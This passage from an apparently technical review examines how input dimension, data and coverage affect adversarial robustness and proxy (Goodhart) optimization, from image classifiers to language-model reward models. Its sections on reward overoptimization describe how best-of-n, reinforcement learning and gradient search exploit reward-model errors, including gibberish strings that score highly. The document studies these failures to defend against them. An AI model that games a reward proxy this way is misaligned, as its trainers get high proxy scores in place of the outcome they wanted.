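The figures of 10 and 20 describe natural photographs, but people would also accept drawings of cats, badly lit cats and cats covered in static. A change too small to see never turns a cat into something else, so the set of all images that people accept as cats extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. The same is true of the set accepted by any network whose confidence varies smoothly, including the most robust networks. Human and machine manifolds therefore all have full dimension in the strict sense. The participation ratio instead measures how evenly a sample's variance is shared among the directions.

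Counting noisy photographs would raise the human figure, but not by enough to close the gap. Suppose we take photographs with a participation ratio of 10 and add random noise with the same total variance. The noise is spread thinly over all 3,072 directions, so the participation ratio rises only to about 40. People could probably still recognize many of these pictures. Drawings and unusual backgrounds would raise the figure further, but nobody has sampled the human set the way Salvatore and colleagues sampled the networks, by starting from noise and adjusting it until a person sees a cat.

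In their own samples, nearly all the images that the networks accepted looked like noise, and recognizable animals appeared only in a few low-dimensional manifolds of the most robust networks. This shows more directly than the dimension estimates that the networks accept a great many images that people would reject, and it doesn't require deciding which images belong in the human set.

### Equal dimension, unequal robustness

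Shafahi and colleagues compared two ten-class image sets with almost the same input dimension. Handwritten digits enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels have 3,136 input numbers, and CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 network was far easier to fool, with or without training on adversarial examples.

They attribute this to CIFAR-10 pictures being more varied and more widely spread through the cube, which their theorem links to greater vulnerability. But they didn't measure the densities, and the tasks differ in other ways. Digits are mostly black and white, so their classes may be farther apart. In *It Is All About Data*, Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023) reviewed 77 papers on how data affect robustness and found that most examine one property at a time, although the properties are hard to change separately. Removing dimensions, for example, also removes features that help tell the classes apart.

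The 18 networks of Salvatore and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison because they all classify the same CIFAR-10 pictures, so the data and the ambient dimension (3,072) are the same for each. Their robust accuracy still ranges from 0% to at least 71%. A designer therefore can't tell from the ambient dimension alone whether small changes will fool a model on every image or on fewer than a third of them.

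## Accuracy, robustness and what robustness costs

An ordinary CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, classifies 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly and 0% under attack. Training on adversarial examples raises robust accuracy but usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. If high dimension makes this trade-off unavoidable, the designer of a proxy has to choose between accuracy and robustness. Even if the trade-off is avoidable, robustness may require more data or a larger model as dimension grows.

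### One reliable cue and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that the trade-off is unavoidable in a simple task. The label is +1 or −1. One input equals the label with probability p, say 95%, and otherwise equals its opposite. Each of d weak inputs equals the label times a small number η, plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. As in the thin-signal example, if η is at least 3/√d, the sign of the weak inputs' average matches the label more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% for the first input alone.

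Suppose an attacker may change every input by 2η. For an example labeled +1, this moves the average of the weak inputs from η to −η, so they look exactly as they would for the other class. If a classifier gets at least a share 1 − δ of unaltered examples right, then its robust accuracy is at most

δ × p / (1 − p).

With p = 95%, this is 19 × δ. A classifier with 96% accuracy can therefore have a robust accuracy of at most 76%, and one with 99% accuracy can have at most 19%.

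The bound follows from cases in which the reliable input points to +1 and the weak inputs point to −1. In ordinary data, this happens for 5% of the examples labeled −1, and an accurate classifier has to follow the weak inputs. Under attack, it happens for 95% of the examples labeled +1, and the same classifier gets them wrong. For each percentage point of accuracy a classifier loses by following the reliable input instead, it gains at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data can't remove this tradeoff, because it applies even to a classifier based on the exact probabilities.

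The dimension d doesn't appear in the bound, but it determines how small the attack can be. With η = 3/√d, the attacker has to change each input by 6/√d. The trade-off therefore needs more than 36 weak inputs, because with 36 or fewer the change is at least 1, which is enough to erase the reliable input too, and then no classifier is robust.

Tsipras and colleagues found a similar pattern in linear classifiers for handwritten digits. A classifier trained only on features that correlated fairly well with the label was robust without adversarial training. Adding more features raised accuracy and lowered robustness. This gives some support to protecting a proxy by giving it fewer inputs, as long as the designer knows which inputs are reliable.

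Many useful cues in photographs may be fragile too. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns that predict the label well but that small changes can disrupt, and they find such patterns throughout standard image sets. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) stresses that these patterns help networks classify new images, so they are not accidents of one training set. This would explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. A network can therefore become fragile by learning something true about its data.

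### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reply that the trade-off is not inherent in real images. They measured the distance between images of different classes as the largest difference in any single pixel value. They excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images.

| Image set | Usual attack size | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
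| --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Some ImageNet classes | 0.005 | 0.180 |

Every distance is more than twice the attack size. If this holds for the classes as a whole, assigning each input to the class with the nearest member gives an accurate and robust classifier, as in Pal and colleagues' later theorem about separated classes. This argument doesn't apply to the task of Tsipras and colleagues, where the classes overlap because the noise has no upper limit.

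However, the measured distances are weak evidence that the classes themselves are separate. If we drew 50,000 examples from the task of Tsipras and colleagues, with 3,072 weak inputs, the closest two examples with different labels would differ by almost 4 in at least one input. Yang and colleagues' argument requires only about 0.22, twice the attack size, so this sample would pass their test even though no classifier for the task is both accurate and robust. High dimension makes the test easier to pass because the distance between two examples is the largest of their differences across thousands of inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't guarantee perfect accuracy beyond the images they measured.

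Their training experiments are more convincing. A CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples generalized poorly, with a robust accuracy of about 93% on its training images but only 44% on test images. They then took TRADES, a training method that penalizes changes in the network's answer, and added dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Robust accuracy on test images rose from 48.6% to 52.3%, and accuracy on unaltered images rose slightly too. At least part of the trade-off in these networks therefore came from how they were trained.

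### How many more examples robustness needs

A large gap between training and test results often means that a model has too little data. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that the amount of data needed for robustness can grow with dimension. They studied data with two classes. The center of each class is a list of d numbers, each typically about 1 in size, and one center is the negative of the other. Each example is its class's center plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation proportional to the fourth root of d.

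One labeled example is then enough to learn a classifier with an error rate of at most 1%. To withstand a change of ε in every input, any learning method needs at least about ε²√d / log d examples, and a simple average succeeds with about ε²√d. Both formulas omit constants that the theorems don't specify, so they show how the requirement grows but not the exact number of examples.

Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates, the centers are made up of +1s and −1s, and the noise in each coordinate has a standard deviation of 5. A learner can multiply its single labeled example by its label and use the result as the weights of a linear classifier. These weights are mostly noise, but that noise is unrelated to the noise in a new example, so it largely cancels out. The typical score is 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, and accuracy is above 99.9%. An attacker can shift every coordinate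 by 0.5 against the sign of its weight, which exploits the noise in the weights as well as the signal. This lowers the score by about 20,000, so accuracy falls almost to zero. Averaging ten examples makes the weights much less noisy, and accuracy under the same attack is then above 99%.

No learning method can avoid the need for more data in this model. After a few examples, the learner's best estimate of each number in the center is close to zero. If every estimate is smaller than ε, the attacker can subtract them all, and the learner then has no way to tell the two classes apart. The learner can resist this attack only when it has enough data for some estimates to exceed ε.

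The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on the kind of data as well as its dimension. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose coordinates are all +1 or −1. Rounding each coordinate to the nearer value undoes any change smaller than 1, so a single example is again enough for a robust classifier. Adding a similar step to networks for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, greatly reduced the data they needed, but it made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

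Some of the extra data can be unlabeled. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split robust error into two parts: how often the answer is wrong on ordinary inputs, and how often it changes under attack. Measuring the second part doesn't require labels. They show that with enough unlabeled data, robust learning can be almost as easy as ordinary learning.

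### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Robustness may also require a larger model. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, consider a model with p adjustable parameters that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions. They measure its smoothness by its Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise in them should allow, then, ignoring logarithms and constants,

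L ≥ √(n × d / p).

Keeping L constant therefore takes about n × d parameters, whereas about n are enough to fit the data with no limit on L. The theorem assumes that the labels contain some noise, the parameters aren't extremely large, and the inputs show concentration of measure.

The proof starts with one fixed function and random labels of +1 and −1. In a concentrated space, a smooth function is close to its average almost everywhere, so it can't be near +1 often and also near −1 often. The probability that it fits all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithms. For one of them to fit, p has to be at least about nd/L². That many parameters is also nearly enough when the points are widely spread, because a model can place a smooth bump at each example, using d numbers for its position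 and one for its height.

For CIFAR-10, where n is 50,000, the law requires about 154 million parameters with the ambient dimension of 3,072, but only 1 million with an intrinsic dimension of 20. The right dimension to use is the one in which the data show concentration of measure. Bubeck and Sellke prove that this is the intrinsic dimension for data on certain curved surfaces, and they hope that something similar holds for photographs. But a surface that is small in scale can behave as if it had more dimensions, so the earlier estimates of 10 to 23 may be too low here.

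Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with published results for handwritten digits, a comparison they called highly speculative. For an effective dimension of 15 to 150, the law predicts 1 million to 10 million parameters, while robust networks needed roughly 200,000 to 3 million. For ImageNet they estimated 10 billion to 100 billion, far more than robust networks had at the time. They assumed 14 million images, but the thousand-class version that researchers normally use has about 1.3 million, which lowers the estimate about tenfold.

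The factor of d also depends on how the data are spread. Peter (2026), in *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, studies data that concentrate less tightly than the original theorem requires. For models with many more parameters than examples, the number of parameters provably needed for a smooth fit then drops from about n × d to about n × √d. Peter cites a result by Wu, Huang and Zhang for arbitrary data in a bounded region, where the lower bound on L is about √(n/p), with no factor of d. Since photographs are localized, the full factor of 3,072 probably doesn't apply to them. Peter also notes that having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness, because some kinds of model stay fragile at every size.

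### Robust accuracy in 2026

These are the leading results on RobustBench, where the CIFAR-10 record dates from 2024. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares the leaderboard's models with ordinary ones.

| Image set | Input numbers | Change allowed in each | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
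| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | about 150,000 | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet score may be slightly too high. The model that achieved it uses an add-on called MeanSparse, and a stronger attack cut the CIFAR-10 score of another MeanSparse model from 75.3% to 73.1%.

CIFAR-100 has the same input size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes instead of 10, and its best robust accuracy is 31 points lower. ImageNet has 49 times as many input numbers and 1,000 classes, but its best robust accuracy is higher than CIFAR-100's. The ImageNet attack can change each input number only half as much, but the whole change can be about 3.5 times as large in Euclidean length. So input dimension alone predicts these accuracies poorly.

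Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) set the CIFAR-10 record in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* and also estimated how far larger scale could raise it. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted a formula to the results. It predicts that robust accuracy will rise slowly and level off at about 90%. Reaching human performance with their methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times what their best model used. The paper calls for better training methods, which could lower that figure.

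The 90% ceiling partly reflects a flaw in the test. In a small study, people also got only about 90% of the attacked images right, because the attack had altered about a tenth of them so much that the original label no longer fit. Their success on the rest is better evidence that a fairly robust classifier of these images can exist than the measured distances are.

The trade-off has narrowed. A leading entry from 2018 has 87.1% standard accuracy and 44.0% robust accuracy, both lower than the 2024 record holder's. According to Bunzel, the average standard accuracy of robust models on ImageNet trailed that of the best ordinary model by 25 points in 2019 and 14 points in 2024. On CIFAR-10, the gap shrank from 12 points to 8. Some of this improvement comes from larger networks and more data, and the yearly averages depend on which models researchers submitted. Still, the early networks could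 clearly be improved, which supports Yang and colleagues but doesn't rule out a smaller trade-off that no training method can remove.

### What carries over to reward models

A designer might conclude from all this that a reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons can't be robust, however well it predicts people's preferences. That conclusion combines proofs about simple data with analogies:

1. **High accuracy can coexist with almost no robustness.** Tsipras and colleagues proved this for their task, and ordinary image classifiers confirm it.
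2. **A reward model's accuracy on held-out preferences therefore says little about its behavior under search.** This is an analogy, though a plausible one. Held-out pairs contain ordinary responses, while a search can produce unusual ones. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) makes the general point that accuracy under fixed conditions often relies on shortcuts that can fail when conditions change. Some top-ranked reward models do give high scores to gibberish.
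3. **Robust learning needs about √d times as many examples.** Schmidt and colleagues proved this for normally distributed data and showed that it fails for some binary data. Applying it to preferences is an analogy. If we count one dimension per token, a text of 2,048 tokens gives a factor of 45, or 4.5 million comparisons in place of 100,000. Counting 2,048 numbers per token gives a factor of 2,048, or about 200 million. Both figures assume that 100,000 comparisons are just enough for ordinary accuracy and that the unknown constant is 1.
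4. **A smooth fit needs about n × d parameters.** Bubeck and Sellke proved this for concentrated data, and nobody has shown that text qualifies. For 100,000 comparisons, the same two ways of counting give about 200 million and 400 billion parameters. A reward model with 8 billion parameters would easily meet the first requirement and fall far short of the second.

Only the third step implies that 100,000 comparisons are too few. In the fourth step, a smaller dataset makes a smooth fit easier because the model has fewer noisy labels to match. The law also doesn't apply if training ends before the model starts to memorize annotators' mistakes.

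The sample estimate may be too pessimistic, because Schmidt and colleagues' learner learns only from labeled examples, while a reward model starts from a language model that has already learned a great deal from text. Unlabeled responses are also easy to generate, so Zhai and colleagues' approach might help. But it requires knowing which changes to a response should not affect the score, which is harder for text than for images.

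Smoothness would also be only a partial defense. It limits how much a small edit can change the score, but a search that moves far enough from ordinary responses can still reach a large error.

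## From the nearest error to the highest score

Someone attacking an image classifier starts from a particular picture and looks for an error close to it, whereas an optimizer searches everywhere it can reach for the highest score. The robustness results so far concern the nearest error, but a designer needs to know how good the top-scoring input really is. A proxy can do badly on one of these tests and well on the other.

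Suppose the input is a single number x between 0 and 100, the true score is x, and the proxy score is x + sin(1000x). This proxy is extremely fragile, because moving x by 0.003 can raise the proxy score by about 2 while barely changing the true score. But its error is never more than 1, so the input with the highest proxy score has a true score within 2 of the best possible. In any number of dimensions, if the error never exceeds e, the input with the highest proxy score has a true score within 2e of the best possible. Nearby errors therefore make optimization dangerous only if some of them are large compared with the differences in true score.

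Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example of the reverse. The world has two features, happiness (x) and beauty (y), and the true score is x + y. Neither feature can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ is at most 20. The proxy measures only happiness, and a small change to the world never changes it by more than the size of that change. Yet if x and y both start at 3, maximizing the proxy takes x to 4.25 and y to 0, so the true score falls from 6 to 4.25. The harm depends on the starting point, since the same optimization raises the true score from 4 to 4.25 if both features start at 2.

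Neth builds on a theorem by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. If every feature uses up resources, maximizing the proxy pushes every omitted feature to its lowest possible value. The number of omitted features can therefore matter a great deal. Suppose 100 features all start at 3, and the sum of 2 raised to each feature's value can't exceed 1,000. Maximizing a proxy with only one feature as input lowers the features' total from 300 to 9.8, because the other 99 are omitted. Maximizing a proxy that adds up all 100 would raise the total to 332.

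### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways in which optimizing a proxy can break its connection to the goal. Dimension could plausibly affect three of them:

| Kind | What goes wrong | Possible role of dimension |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | Selecting for a high proxy score also selects for upward error | More weights to estimate from the same data |
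| Extremal | The search reaches inputs where the learned relationship no longer holds | More directions that the data leave untested |
| Causal | An intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal, as when a teacher alters test scores | None directly |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy, as when people supposedly bred cobras to collect a bounty on dead ones | More inputs to manipulate |

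Extremal failures come in two forms. A model may be too simple, like a straight line fitted to a curve that bends only slightly within the data. Or the relationship may change, as when an instrument reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was designed for.

The label "adversarial" is a little confusing here, because an adversarial example found by a designer's own optimizer is an extremal failure in this scheme, since nobody with other goals is involved. Regressional and extremal failures are the two most relevant to the conjecture, and a linear model is simple enough that we can calculate both.

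### A linear proxy with noisy weights

Suppose each input x is a list of d numbers and its true score is the weighted sum w·x. The vector of weights w has length 1, so the true score rises by at most 1 per unit of distance. Engineers fit the proxy to N scored examples, and each score contains random noise with variance s². If the d numbers vary independently with variance 1, and N is much larger than d, the error in each estimated weight has a variance of about s²/N.

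Adding this up over d weights gives the noise a squared length of about s²d/N. In high dimension the noise is nearly perpendicular to w, so the proxy's list of weights has a squared length of about 1 + s²d/N. An optimizer that starts at zero and may move a distance R gets the highest proxy score by moving straight along these weights. At that point,

proxy score = R × √(1 + s²d/N)

true score = R / √(1 + s²d/N)

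true score / proxy score = 1 / (1 + s²d/N).

With a noise variance of 9 and 100,000 examples, this gives:

| Dimensions | Proxy score | True score | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 1.004 × R | 0.996 × R | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 1.38 × R | 0.73 × R | 0.53 |

Dimension matters in this model. With 10,000 dimensions, nearly half of the proxy score is error, and the designer gets 73% of the true score that a perfect proxy would have delivered. But the true score keeps rising in proportion to R, so stopping early would gain nothing. Increasing the data to a million examples raises the ratio for 10,000 dimensions to 0.92.

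This is a regressional failure, like the earlier example of two normal variables. In the 10,000-dimensional case, the proxy and true scores have a correlation of 0.73 across random inputs, close to the 0.8 in that example. High dimension can therefore waste much of the optimization without causing a failure anything like the smile maximizer.

### Adding free directions

The linear model assumes that the training data vary in every direction. If some directions are free, the proxy can keep a slope along them that training never corrected. Suppose that moving along the free directions raises the proxy score by up to *a* per unit of distance. Suppose also that it lowers the true score by *c* times the squared distance, because inputs far from ordinary ones gradually become worthless. To isolate this effect, let the proxy be exact in all other directions.

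The proxy then has a slope of 1 in the useful direction and a in the free ones, for a total slope of √(1 + a²). A move of length R straight uphill covers R/√(1 + a²) in the useful direction and aR/√(1 + a²) in the free ones. The true score is therefore

R/√(1 + a²) − c × R² × a²/(1 + a²).

With a = 0.5 and c = 0.1, it changes as follows:

| Distance moved (R) | Proxy score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- |
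| 10 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| 22 | 24.6 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 33.5 | 8.8 |
| 45 | 50.3 | −0.3 |
| 60 | 67.1 | −18.3 |

The true score peaks near R = 22 and falls back to zero near R = 45, while the proxy score keeps rising. This is an extremal failure, and it requires only a modest slope in the wrong direction and harm that grows faster than the benefit.

The highest true score the optimizer passes through is 1/(4ca²), so it depends strongly on a. How a depends on dimension is less clear. With half the neurons active, Melamed and colleagues guarantee a slope of about 0.5 if nearly all directions are free and 0.05 if 1% are. If the actual slopes equaled these values and c were 0.1, the true score would peak at about 10 and 1,000 respectively, whatever the total number of dimensions. If instead every free direction kept a slope of the same fixed size, a² would be proportional to the number of free directions,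 so doubling that number would halve the peak.

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured a rise and fall of this shape when they used best-of-n selection against reward models. Their result is only weak evidence for free directions, because any steady benefit combined with a faster-growing harm produces a similar curve, and best-of-n can hardly move far in directions where samples vary little.

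### How far selection can move

The number of dimensions affects which errors exist, but the strength of the optimization determines which ones the search can find. For best-of-1,000, the bound log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence is about 5.9 nats. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, long treated as exact, is an upper bound and that the true divergence can be much lower. If a model has only two equally likely responses, the divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however many samples are drawn. The formula is accurate when even the most likely response is so improbable that the n samples almost never contain duplicates, which is typical of long responses.

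If the scores have light tails, as normally distributed ones do, those nats can raise the average score by at most √(2 × KL) standard deviations. This bound appears in Mroueh (2024), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*. For best-of-1,000 it is 3.4 standard deviations, slightly above 3.24, the expected highest score among 1,000 normal draws. Neither formula contains the dimension of the input. A gain of 10 standard deviations would take at least 50 nats, or about 10²² samples, regardless of response length.

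In the model with free directions, suppose that samples vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The true score peaks 22 units up the proxy's slope. Reaching that point by best-of-n selection would take about 250 nats, or roughly 10¹⁰⁹ samples, while gradient ascent with steps of length 1 gets there in 22 steps. If the samples don't vary at all in the free directions, selection can never move along them, because best-of-n always returns something the starting model generated. Gradient ascent on the input isn't limited to those samples.

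Yet best-of-n does fail in practice. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used an open reward model to choose among answers to grade-school math problems. As the number of candidates grew, accuracy rose at first, then fell. So the reward model must overrate some wrong answers that language models ordinarily produce, and best-of-n can find them by sampling.

In reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β, perfect training multiplies each response's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If the proxy overrates a response by 2 points, that response's probability is multiplied by an extra e^(2/β) before rescaling, which is about 7 for β = 1 and about 22,000 for β = 0.2. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) shows that the gap between optimizing the proxy and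 optimizing the true objective can grow exponentially in this way, with both the proxy's error and 1/β.

They also worked out the largest possible gain in reward for a given KL divergence. In tests on safety and summarization, best-of-n came close to this limit, while three common training methods fell well short. A method's KL divergence is therefore an imperfect guide to how hard it has optimized the score.

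Averaging several reward models is one defense. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that if the models' errors are unbiased and unrelated, the result of optimizing the average approaches the result of optimizing the true objective as the number of models grows. Averaging doesn't remove errors that all the models share. In the free-direction example, averaging ten proxies with unrelated leftover slopes would typically cut a² tenfold and raise the peak true score from 10 to 100. Reward models built from the same language model probably share some of their slopes, so the real benefit would be smaller.

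### When errors have heavy tails

The limit of √(2 × KL) doesn't apply to scores with heavy tails, where the chance of exceeding a value t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that, for such scores, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model.

Their construction picks a high threshold t and raises the probability of responses that score above t to c/t. This adds roughly c or more to the average score, however large t is. The cost in nats is about c/t times the logarithm of the factor by which the probability went up. Suppose the starting model exceeds a score of t with probability 1/t³, and we want to raise the average by at least 10:

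| Threshold | Probability before | Probability after | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10⁹ | 1 in 100 | 0.15 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 nats |

For normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1, the same gain would require at least 50 nats. In the second row, the new model behaves like the old one 99,999 times out of 100,000. If true values have light tails, such a small change can hardly improve them, so nearly all of the gain is error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart. They note that it is one of several ways to get a high score, and that training may not lead to it. Capping the reward would rule it out.

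If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no ceiling, the average true value rises without limit as the penalty weakens. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds that with independent errors of any kind, selecting for a high proxy score never does worse on average than choosing at random. The free-direction model does worse than its starting point beyond R = 45 because its errors aren't independent of true value. The same movement raises the proxy's error and lowers the true score.

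Dependence can also spoil selection when errors are unbiased and have light tails. Kwa and colleagues consider true values with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy's errors have a standard deviation of 2 for responses whose true value is between −1 and 1, and are zero for all others. About one response in a thousand is a middling one that scores above 6 because of a large error, while only one in a billion deserves such a score. Raising the threshold further therefore keeps selecting middling responses. (Kwa and colleagues say that the average true value tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because a higher true value makes it easier to pass the threshold, but it still can't keep rising.)

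To find out which case applies in practice, they scored 30,000 strings of random tokens with each of two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They also used the larger model, Starling 7B-alpha, to score 16,000 texts generated by a Llama chat model. The score distributions were mostly close to normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify, but its scores for the generated texts showed no sign of a heavy tail. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, although samples of this size can't rule out rare extreme values.

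They therefore also searched for high-scoring strings directly, using gradients to choose which tokens to replace. The best string they found scored only about 2.2, and its probability under the Llama model was about e⁻¹³⁴⁰. A model that produced this string 1% of the time and otherwise behaved normally would have a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original, yet its average score would rise by less than 0.03. Best-of-n would need around 10⁵⁸² samples to produce the string once. So a guided search can find a string that sampling would almost never produce and that a KL penalty strongly discourages. Each of the string's 133 tokens contributed about 10 nats of improbability on average, so a longer string of the same kind would be even less likely and incur a larger penalty.

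These measurements don't explain why the true score falls under strong optimization with other reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors depend on true value, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. Another possible explanation is that those other reward models have heavier tails.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that a proxy's error is unlikely to have a thinner tail than the true objective, because the error can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. But many dimensions don't produce a heavy tail by themselves. The sum of many independent errors of similar size is close to normal. This is the case in the linear model, where extra dimensions increase the variance but leave the tails light. A heavy tail would have to come from something else, such as a single feature that occasionally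 takes an extreme value. More dimensions may make such a feature more likely to exist, but this is a weaker claim than the paper's.

### Whether the data cover what the optimizer finds

Coverage, which is how well the training data or the starting model's samples represent the inputs that the optimizer might choose, can also predict failure. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a reward that is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the numbers in the last layer of a language model. Engineers learn the weights from n comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry formula.

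Their method is deliberately pessimistic. It considers all the weights that fit the comparisons reasonably well, and judges each way of responding by the lowest average reward that any of those weights gives it. With high probability, the loss compared with the best possible responses is then at most about

√(d/n) × coverage factor,

times a constant. The coverage factor is large when the best responses differ from typical ones in a direction along which the compared responses hardly differed. If the difference has length 1 and the compared responses typically differed by v along it, the factor is about 1/v.

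Dimension and coverage can both loosen the bound. With 100,000 comparisons, going from 100 features to 10,000 raises √(d/n) from 0.03 to 0.32, a tenfold increase. If compared responses typically differ by 0.01 along the relevant direction instead of 1, the coverage factor rises a hundredfold. Ten thousand features with good coverage can therefore be safer than a hundred with poor coverage. As v approaches zero, the comparisons no longer constrain that direction and the bound guarantees nothing useful. Zhu and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better than this in the worst case, so the worst-case error does depend on dimension.

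They also give an example with only four actions. Choosing the action with the highest ordinary estimate loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the engineers collect, because their sampling of pairs leaves some actions poorly covered. This is the optimizer's curse again, since the poorly covered actions have the noisiest estimates. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n here. Pessimism helps because the data then have to cover only good responses, rather than every response the optimizer could pick by mistake.

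The bounds that Huang and colleagues derive for best-of-n don't contain the dimension at all. They depend on two quantities. One is ε, the proxy's typical error (the root mean square) on the starting model's own responses. The other is a coverage coefficient C, which shows how far the starting model's responses are from the good ones we would like to get. If the target is a random choice from the best 4% of responses, C is 25. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the loss from best-of-n compared with this target is at most

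C/n + √n × ε

when scores range from 0 to 1. The first term falls as n grows, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises, because it is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one.

A simple example illustrates the second term. Suppose a proxy overrates 1% of responses by a full point and scores the rest correctly. Its mean squared error is 0.01, so its typical (root-mean-square) error is 0.1. Best-of-100 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one of the overrated responses and will probably choose it, so the search usually ends at one of the proxy's worst errors even though its average error is small. This result doesn't depend on how many numbers describe a response.

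Better algorithms can avoid part of the damage. Huang and colleagues propose one that raises a response's probability in proportion to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. Under a KL penalty the probability rises exponentially with the score, so a large error has a much bigger effect. Drawing more samples doesn't steadily worsen the new method's results as it does with best-of-n, and on the math problems its accuracy stayed roughly level where best-of-n got worse. But for any algorithm there are cases in which the loss is at least ¼ × √C × ε, which is 0.125 for C = 25 and ε = 0.1.

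Dimension can still affect the bounds through ε. In the linear model, the mean squared error on ordinary inputs is s²d/N, so more dimensions mean a larger error unless the amount of data grows in proportion. However, a designer can measure this error on held-out responses, and it is a poor guide to the error on inputs that the starting model never produces. For those inputs the coverage coefficient is infinite, so the bounds guarantee nothing when gradient ascent leaves the range of ordinary responses.

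High dimension also makes good coverage harder, because the comparisons have to vary along more directions. But the data don't have to cover the whole space. Zhu and colleagues suggest collecting new comparisons between responses that differ in ways the existing data cover poorly. A designer could go further and send annotators the inputs the optimizer has just found, then retrain the proxy on their judgments. The number of judgments needed would depend on how many kinds of error the optimizer can find, and there may be far fewer of these than there are dimensions.

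## Experiments on reward models that read text

To see when optimization goes wrong, researchers need the true score of every response the search produces, and collecting all of these scores from people would be slow and expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They then trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs, optimized a language model against each proxy, and recorded how the gold score changed.

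### Two curves for the rise and fall

The gold score rose and then fell, and its path depended on d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-n sampling, the curve that fitted best was

gold score = d × (α − β × d),

and for reinforcement learning it was

gold score = d × (α − β × log d).

The starting model scores zero. The constant α describes how quickly optimization raises the gold score at first, and β describes how strongly it lowers the score later. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n reaches its highest gold score of 1.25 at about 6 nats and falls back to zero at 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples per prompt. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to 1,000 samples, or about 6 nats, and it predicted the result well when they tested it with 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats.

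Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to extremal failure, in Manheim and Garrabrant's classification, because the score would keep rising if the only error were independent, normally distributed noise.

Larger proxies were more robust to optimization. As the parameter count grew, β fell smoothly, roughly with its logarithm, and the peak gold score rose. More data also helped, but proxies of every size were hardly better than chance with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many comparisons made a substantial difference, whereas training four times on the same comparisons had no effect.

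The size of the language model being optimized had little effect on when its gold score peaked. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. The larger model gained less, because it started from a higher score.

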